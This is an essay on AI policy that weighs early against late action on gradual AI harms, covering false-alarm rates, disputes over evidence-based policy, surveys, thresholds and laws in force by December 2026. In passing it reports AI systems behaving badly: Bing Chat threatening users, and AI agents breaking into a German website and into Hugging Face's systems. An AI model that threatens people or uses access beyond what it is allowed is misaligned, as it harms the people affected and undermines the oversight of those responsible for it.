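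So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been largely right about the economy as a whole, where output and employment have changed little. Their argument is weaker for harms that need no reorganisation of work. A student can hand homework to a chatbot on the day it is released, and a lonely person can become attached to one within weeks. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they make a similar concession about deliberate misuse, where an attacker does not have to wait for a company to change its procedures.

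Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that people will notice what is happening. The flash crash was easy to respond to because it was sudden and everyone in the market saw it. Asbestos spread over decades, and the response was still slow. When a technology spreads slowly, people have more time to act, but the change in any one year is smaller and harder to detect.

### Leaving problems to later AI

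Acting later might even achieve more than acting early if much better AI were available by then. People could concentrate on making advanced AI do what they intend, and then ask it to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, extra effort to find drugs without it will matter only until then.

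They argue that other problems cannot wait. Some will arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI may be able to disrupt public reasoning before it can help protect it, and a group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would control whatever more capable AI came later. Others can be solved only for a limited time. Governments are likely to reach important agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the previous major one lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any changes. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one in five chance of having all of it. They could agree to share while neither knows who will lead, but the eventual winner would have no reason to.

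Some solutions take time, however good the AI. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve terms of several years, and people can only learn so fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 packed into ten years. If political events had sped up to match, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. If AI speeds up technology but not institutions, a response that takes two years will come after what would once have been 20 years of technological change.

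Their test separates the gradual harms that can wait from those that cannot quite well. Lost skills may be left for later, at least in work that machines will soon do reliably, and better AI might be an excellent teacher for people who want to recover them. A profession that needs ten years to train its senior staff cannot wait in the same way. Unreliable public knowledge is even less suitable to leave for later, because people would need reliable knowledge to judge whether the later AI deserved their trust. Later AI also could not collect baseline data that nobody recorded in 2026.

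Leaving a problem for superintelligent AI to solve assumes that this AI, which does not yet exist, will arrive soon enough and be trustworthy. If it is 40 years away, the problem will grow for 40 years. If people fail to make it trustworthy, leaving problems to it will not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave aside much of the difficulty of making it trustworthy, because others have written about it at length.

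### Resilience and narrow restrictions

Most critics of early action object to particular measures, and few recommend doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than restrict AI, because people can strengthen hospitals, newspapers and computer networks without knowing what will go wrong. They recommend "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Examples are early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press.

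These are also early measures, and in the worked example they can make waiting cheaper than acting early. Suppose late action would avert only 30% of the harm, so that waiting costs 16 and acting early costs 10. If spending 1 now on monitoring and preparation would raise that share to 70%, waiting would cost 8, for a total of 9. The advantage disappears if preparation costs more than 2 or raises the share to less than 65%.

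Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together and legislators to pay for it, while a single official can sign an order to a few AI companies. Some ways of building resilience could also backfire. Kapoor and Narayanan support releasing models openly so that more defenders can use them, but say that this would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI would also wear down resilience itself. If AI causes doctors to lose their skills, for example, a hospital cannot rely on them as a backup.

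Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, would allow restrictions, but in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) he wants them "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" because a broad measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes them harder for terrorists to obtain but gives a few people a great deal of power. In one of his scenarios, a terrorist attack involving AI leads the US government to keep new models from the public. Companies continue to develop them in secret, China starts its own secret programme, and whichever side thinks it has a temporary lead is tempted to strike first.

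Yet Barak also guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with no single cause, in which job losses, inequality, distrust, small accidents and abrupt policy changes combine. Restrictions on specific measurable risks would do little to prevent that. He proposes broader remedies, such as sharing the economic gains widely and giving courts, legislators and journalists strong AI to oversee governments.

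Barak also doubts that a pause in AI development would give society useful time to adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and a gradual, politically disputed harm is more like climate change. This is a strong objection to buying time without a plan for using it, but a weaker one to measures that are useful in themselves, such as testing whether people can still do their jobs without AI.

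### How often precaution is a false alarm

Critics often say that precaution usually turns out to be unnecessary, in which case its costs would soon add up. The main attempt to count such cases is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. It develops an earlier analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched for hazards that somebody had described as over-regulated or imaginary, and found 88. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was later "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk was not real.

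Only four of the 88 cases qualified. The United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs, and encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it feared a blight that did not return. About a third of the cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and in about another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, or cases where critics considered only part of the risk.

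The review shows that many famous examples of over-regulation were not over-regulation, but it does not show that only 5% of precautionary measures are mistaken. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the review's criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network also questioned how the 2013 volume defined a false alarm. The treatment of unsettled cases matters most. If half of them eventually proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19, more than a fifth of the total. One unsettled case was the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no good evidence that they do.

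The 88 cases are also a list of critics' complaints, not a sample of precautionary measures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such measures are false alarms. The definition also excludes false alarms that do damage without leading to regulation. No health authority stopped recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of the false claim that it caused autism, but the claim frightened parents in Britain, and fewer children were vaccinated.

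Acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford responded with a $135 million vaccination programme. The 1968 pandemic had cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was more than about one in 30, even without counting the lives it might save.

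An adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have preserved much of the option value. Officials feared that distributing it would then take too long, since in 1957 flu had spread widely before doctors had given a third of the available doses. The programme went ahead and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came. Some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis, and a few died from it. Hansen and Tickner also note that the programme diverted resources from other serious health risks.

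The frequency of false alarms matters less than how much people lose from each one. In the worked example the harm is imaginary four times out of five, but acting early still leads to a smaller average loss if people lose only what they spent and late action would avert less than 60% of a real harm. The greatest danger is that a rule stays in force after the reason for it has gone. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that such software give the authorities a secret means of access, and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, the loss would have been far greater than what the government spent on enforcing them.

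Badly designed categories can have a similar effect. A law that classed every use of AI in insurance as high-risk would apply the same rules to a program that reads scanned forms as to one that refuses claims. Narayanan and Kapoor use examples like this to argue for flexible rules, and say these examples are not arguments against regulation.

### Whether future harms distract from present ones

Critics object that spending money and attention on harms that may never happen takes them away from people whom AI is hurting now, such as victims of fake sexual images. Lazar notes that critics made the same complaint about research on the ethics of nanotechnology two decades ago. Today's critics also complain that anyone who warns about very powerful future AI helps AI companies advertise their products.

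Some evidence weighs against the claim about attention. In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read news about catastrophic risks from AI. The news made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. However, the experiments measured public opinion. Legislatures have limited days in session and research funds have limited budgets, so a new priority there is more likely to displace an old one.

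Acting on gradual harms often helps people both now and in the future. Fewer junior programmers are finding jobs now, and a shortage of senior ones would come later. An annual test of doctors working without AI would protect today's patients and provide a baseline for 2036. Warnings about such harms are also unlikely to help sell AI, since people have no reason to buy software that might weaken their judgement. The objection that preparing for future harms neglects present ones is stronger against costly preparations for a single speculative danger, which would bring no benefit if the danger never materialised.

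### Weak and strong versions of precaution

People who argue about the precautionary principle often mean different things by it. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a strong version, nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown that it will do no harm. Other versions fall in between, and *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) includes a table, based on work by Garnett and Parsons, for judging how strongly a decision applies the principle.

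The weak version is hard to reject. It rules out one bad argument, that people should do nothing until they are certain, but it does not establish when they should act. Because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, deciding that still requires the kind of comparison made in the worked example.

The strong version of the precautionary principle is clear but impossible to follow, because a developer cannot show that a system with a billion users and countless uses will never do harm. A deeper problem, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out, is that precautions carry risks too, so the principle would forbid them as well if applied consistently. In the Swedish trial of breast screening, AI helped to find cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected at that stage. Banning such software until somebody had proved it harmless would have left the women with those cancers at risk.

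Some opposition to precaution is less principled. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* attributes much of the opposition to businesses that expect short-term costs, and to scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. But even a self-interested opponent can be right that a particular measure would cost too much.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a measure needs a stronger justification the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The worked example supports a similar rule for measures that are hard to reverse. If late action would avert half the harm, a measure that lets people recover half their money after a false alarm is worth taking once the probability of harm exceeds 9%. The threshold rises to 17%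 if they would lose all their money, and to 33% if the measure would become entrenched.

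## How much evidence to require, and what can be done meanwhile

Using thresholds like these requires some estimate of how probable a harm is, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Researchers who all want AI policy to rest on evidence disagree about whether governments should wait for it or start by making companies produce it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Newsom said that policy had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Days earlier, 17 researchers had made a similar argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They said that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law passed without a clear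 understanding of the risk might do more harm than good.

They still wanted governments to act, through research into many kinds of risk, systems to detect dangers early, and a "blueprint" pairing possible future conditions, such as a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will ever arise could still agree on what to do if it did.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof will lead governments to systematically neglect some dangers. One cause of the bias is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft corrected the fault but never published a report on its cause. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's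 agents broke into a German website in May 2026 and that company officials knew for weeks without telling the public.

Selective disclosure can distort the evidence in a whole field, as it did with antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. Of the published trials, 94% appeared to show that the drug worked, but the regulator judged that only 51% of all 74 did. The researchers could discover this only because companies had to give the regulator their unpublished results too. AI companies have no general duty to give regulators their studies of how their products affect users.

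Ease of measurement is another source of bias. Developers can easily find a model's open insults to a group of people and train them away, but subtler prejudices in its choice of words are harder to detect and have persisted. Most of the gradual harms of AI are similarly hard to detect.

Casper and colleagues also blame industry's ties to research. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose, although it later included a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

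Some evidence suggests that companies do not overwhelm regulators with research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments about AI submitted to US agencies. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But counting citations cannot show which studies companies paid for or never published.

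Evidence can also be biased towards harm, a possibility Casper and colleagues do not discuss. News reports are much more likely to feature someone a chatbot has hurt than someone it has helped. Correcting the biases would therefore sometimes make AI look safer, though this does not weaken the case for better evidence.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on substance, which limit what developers may do with AI, from rules on process, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a rule on substance, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a rule on process. Poor understanding of a danger can be a good reason to postpone a rule on substance, which may turn out to be wrong, but it is also a reason to adopt rules on process sooner, because they supply the missing information.

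The paper proposes 15 such measures. Developers of the most capable models would register them with the government, assess their risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. The proposal most relevant to gradual harm is that developers should monitor how people use a model after its release and report periodically on its effects. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared, only the European Union (EU) required this in February 2025.

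Most of the measures require companies to write things down. Lawyers often advise against this, because an engineer's email about a danger can help someone sue the company. Casper and colleagues would require every developer to keep records and let courts compare each developer's records with its competitors'. A company that had avoided looking for a danger would be in a worse position than one that had looked.

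Companies may object that this is too much work, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people they were necessary. The second answer is stronger than the first. Some process rules are expensive, and requiring an independent assessment before release can delay a product as much as a rule on substance can.

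In practice the two sides are fairly close. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency and the reporting of harmful events, and suggest a registry of capable models might help. But they want further study of what companies should disclose and to whom, while Casper and colleagues think governments already know enough to require disclosure. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on gradual harm, because nobody can go back and collect baseline data that wasn't recorded at the time.

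### Modelling, history and marginal risk

After his veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered their report for California in June 2025. They argue that evidence should include computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with historical cases, as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage.

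That prediction rests on well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a society responds to AI. A simulation of people who depend on chatbots mostly reflects its designers' assumptions about dependence. Modelling and history can justify investigating a danger or taking cheap precautions, but they are a weak basis for estimating how large the danger is.

The California report also advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. This prevents them from blaming AI for old problems, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new version of a chatbot makes its users 3% less likely to check an answer than the last one did, and a regulator ignores changes of less than 5%. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, ten versions will pass, although users will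 have become 26% less likely to check. If it compares each version with the situation before the first, it will notice the decline at the second version.

The report leaves AI's effects on work for others to study. It focuses on the most capable models, as the governor requested, but many gradual harms come from ordinary products.

### Early measures, from cheap to drastic

The table lists possible early measures, starting roughly with those that cost least and are easiest to reverse.

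| Measure | Cost and reversibility | Harm it could reveal or contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline surveys and long-term studies | Cheap; easy to stop | Lost skills, loneliness, fewer junior jobs | Slow, and often unable to show the cause |
| Incident reporting | Cheap; easy to change | Dangerous advice, break-ins by AI agents | Misses harm without a distinct event |
| Whistleblower protection | Cheap; easy to change | Dangers that a company knows of and conceals | Reveals only what employees know |
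| Access for outside researchers | Moderate; nobody can recall leaked data | Sycophancy, emotional dependence, hidden faults | Risks to users' privacy |
| Thresholds that trigger agreed action | Cheap to set; later cost depends on the action | Any harm that people can measure regularly | False alarms and missed declines |
| Preserved skills and fallback systems | Moderate and continuing; easy to stop, hard to restart | Deskilling, failures of a shared model | Slower or worse service in the meantime |
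| Limits on capability | Expensive; may become entrenched | Sudden dangers from more powerful AI | Do little about AI already in use |

Surveys are a cheap way to gather evidence because governments already run large ones. Interviewers for the US Current Population Survey ask about 60,000 households a month about their work, and interview many people again a year later. If they also regularly asked about AI use, economists could see whether the heaviest users were more likely to change occupation or lose their jobs. A discussion draft by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have ordered federal agencies to add such questions, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

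The same draft would have made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* notes. That rule would miss the main change researchers have found so far, which is that employers have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people. The survey questions would be much more useful. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its drafters split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the floor of the House by mid-September.

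Outside researchers need permission as well as access. According to the California report, companies' terms of use often forbid safety research, so someone who exposes a fault risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 asking for legal protection. Such protection would help researchers find dangerous answers, but they would also need companies' usage data to study slow changes in users, and companies disclose very little of it. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored 15% on average for information about the effects of their models in use, their worst result in any area.

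Whistleblowers can sometimes fill that gap. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Such a survey cannot prove that Instagram was the cause, but outsiders had not known the company was asking users about this. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. It would not cover an employee who reported only that a chatbot seemed to be making its users lonelier.

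### Agreeing on a response in advance

With a threshold, or tripwire, people commit to act if a measurement reaches a certain level. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, proposed this approach in 2024 for dangerous capabilities. Companies would face strict security rules only once a model had a capability such as giving useful advice to a terrorist. Sceptics could accept this because it imposes little burden if the capability never appears.

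Thresholds could work for gradual harm too. Suppose a group of hospitals knows that its doctors found growths in 28% of patients before AI. Each year it examines 820 procedures performed without the software, and it has agreed to act if the rate is below 25%. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years, so the hospitals would have about a 25% chance of at least one in ten years. If the doctors' true rate fell to 22%, the hospitals would have a 98% chance of noticing that year. If it fell only to 26%, they would have a 26% chance.

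The first agreed action should therefore be easy to carry out. If the hospitals repeated the test before doing anything else, the chance of a false alarm in any one year would drop below 0.1%, and they would still catch a fall to 22% about 96% of the time. Retraining doctors or changing the software could wait for the second result. The hospitals would still miss small declines unless they tested more procedures or combined several years of results.

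Preserving skills can harm patients as well as cost money. In the Swedish trial, breast screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it. If a country screened 100,000 women a year and examined 5% of them without AI to keep its radiologists in practice, it would miss about seven cancers a year that AI would have helped to find. Radiologists could avoid this by recording their own reading before seeing the software's. This would use up some of the time that AI saves, but every patient would still benefit from AI. It is harder to do this in colonoscopy because the doctor searches during the procedure.

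### Limits on how capable AI may become

The most drastic measures would limit AI's abilities. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also warned that companies limited in this way would rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for achieving results.

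Dario Amodei published a different outline the same day as OpenAI's proposal. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline includes risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

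A 90-day wait might be long enough to find a security flaw or a dangerous capability, but it is far too short to reveal a loss of skill or a shortage of senior workers. Limits on future models also would not stop a harm that today's models are already doing to a billion users, though they might prevent it from growing. People who mainly fear gradual harm therefore have less reason to support such limits than people who fear a sudden loss of control.

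### What was in force by December 2026

| Law or commitment | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Assess systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Make safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
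| Illinois audit requirement | Starts in 2028 | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Internal and external auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Report incidents and accept independent review |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Obtain approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and accept government testing |

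The dates for the American states come from Tam's *United States*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that six chief executives signed the White House accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Reuters reports that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but may have no reason to look for harms those promises don't cover.

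None of the three federal bills is law. Any that Congress does not pass before its new members take office in January must be reintroduced, and Trump has opposed measures that might hold the industry back. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the act would require incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger rules.

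The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Such oversight could slow one form of gradual disempowerment, in which AI companies hand their own research to AI. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028.

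### Whether these rules would reveal gradual harm

Most of these laws and bills target sudden disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident. A product that contributed to one suicide a week would be linked to 52 deaths a year without causing such an incident. Developers must also report some smaller events, such as an injury after they lose control of a model, but they don't have to report a slow change in their users.

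Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a similar threshold. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft for making dangerous models harder to stop. However, a narrow test makes more sense for blocking a product than for collecting information. A government could require evidence of imminent disaster before it stopped a release and still ask companies for yearly data on much slower harms.

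Even rules for sudden incidents can have gaps. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report dangerous incidents within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

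The EU's rules are broader. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, with no minimum number of victims. Systemic risks include harm to public health and society as a whole, and the accompanying code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. A regulator could use these provisions to ask about emotional dependence or a decline in users' judgement. But a company will report an incident only if somebody notices it and connects it with AI, which is least likely when the harm is gradual.

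A less prominent Californian law may produce more useful figures. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. Hardly any other AI law provides a regular official count of a possible sign of harm. Like other incident counts, this one could change because of changes in users' distress, chatbot use or the detection of distress. If companies also reported how many users they had and recorded each change to their detection software, researchers could begin to separate the three.
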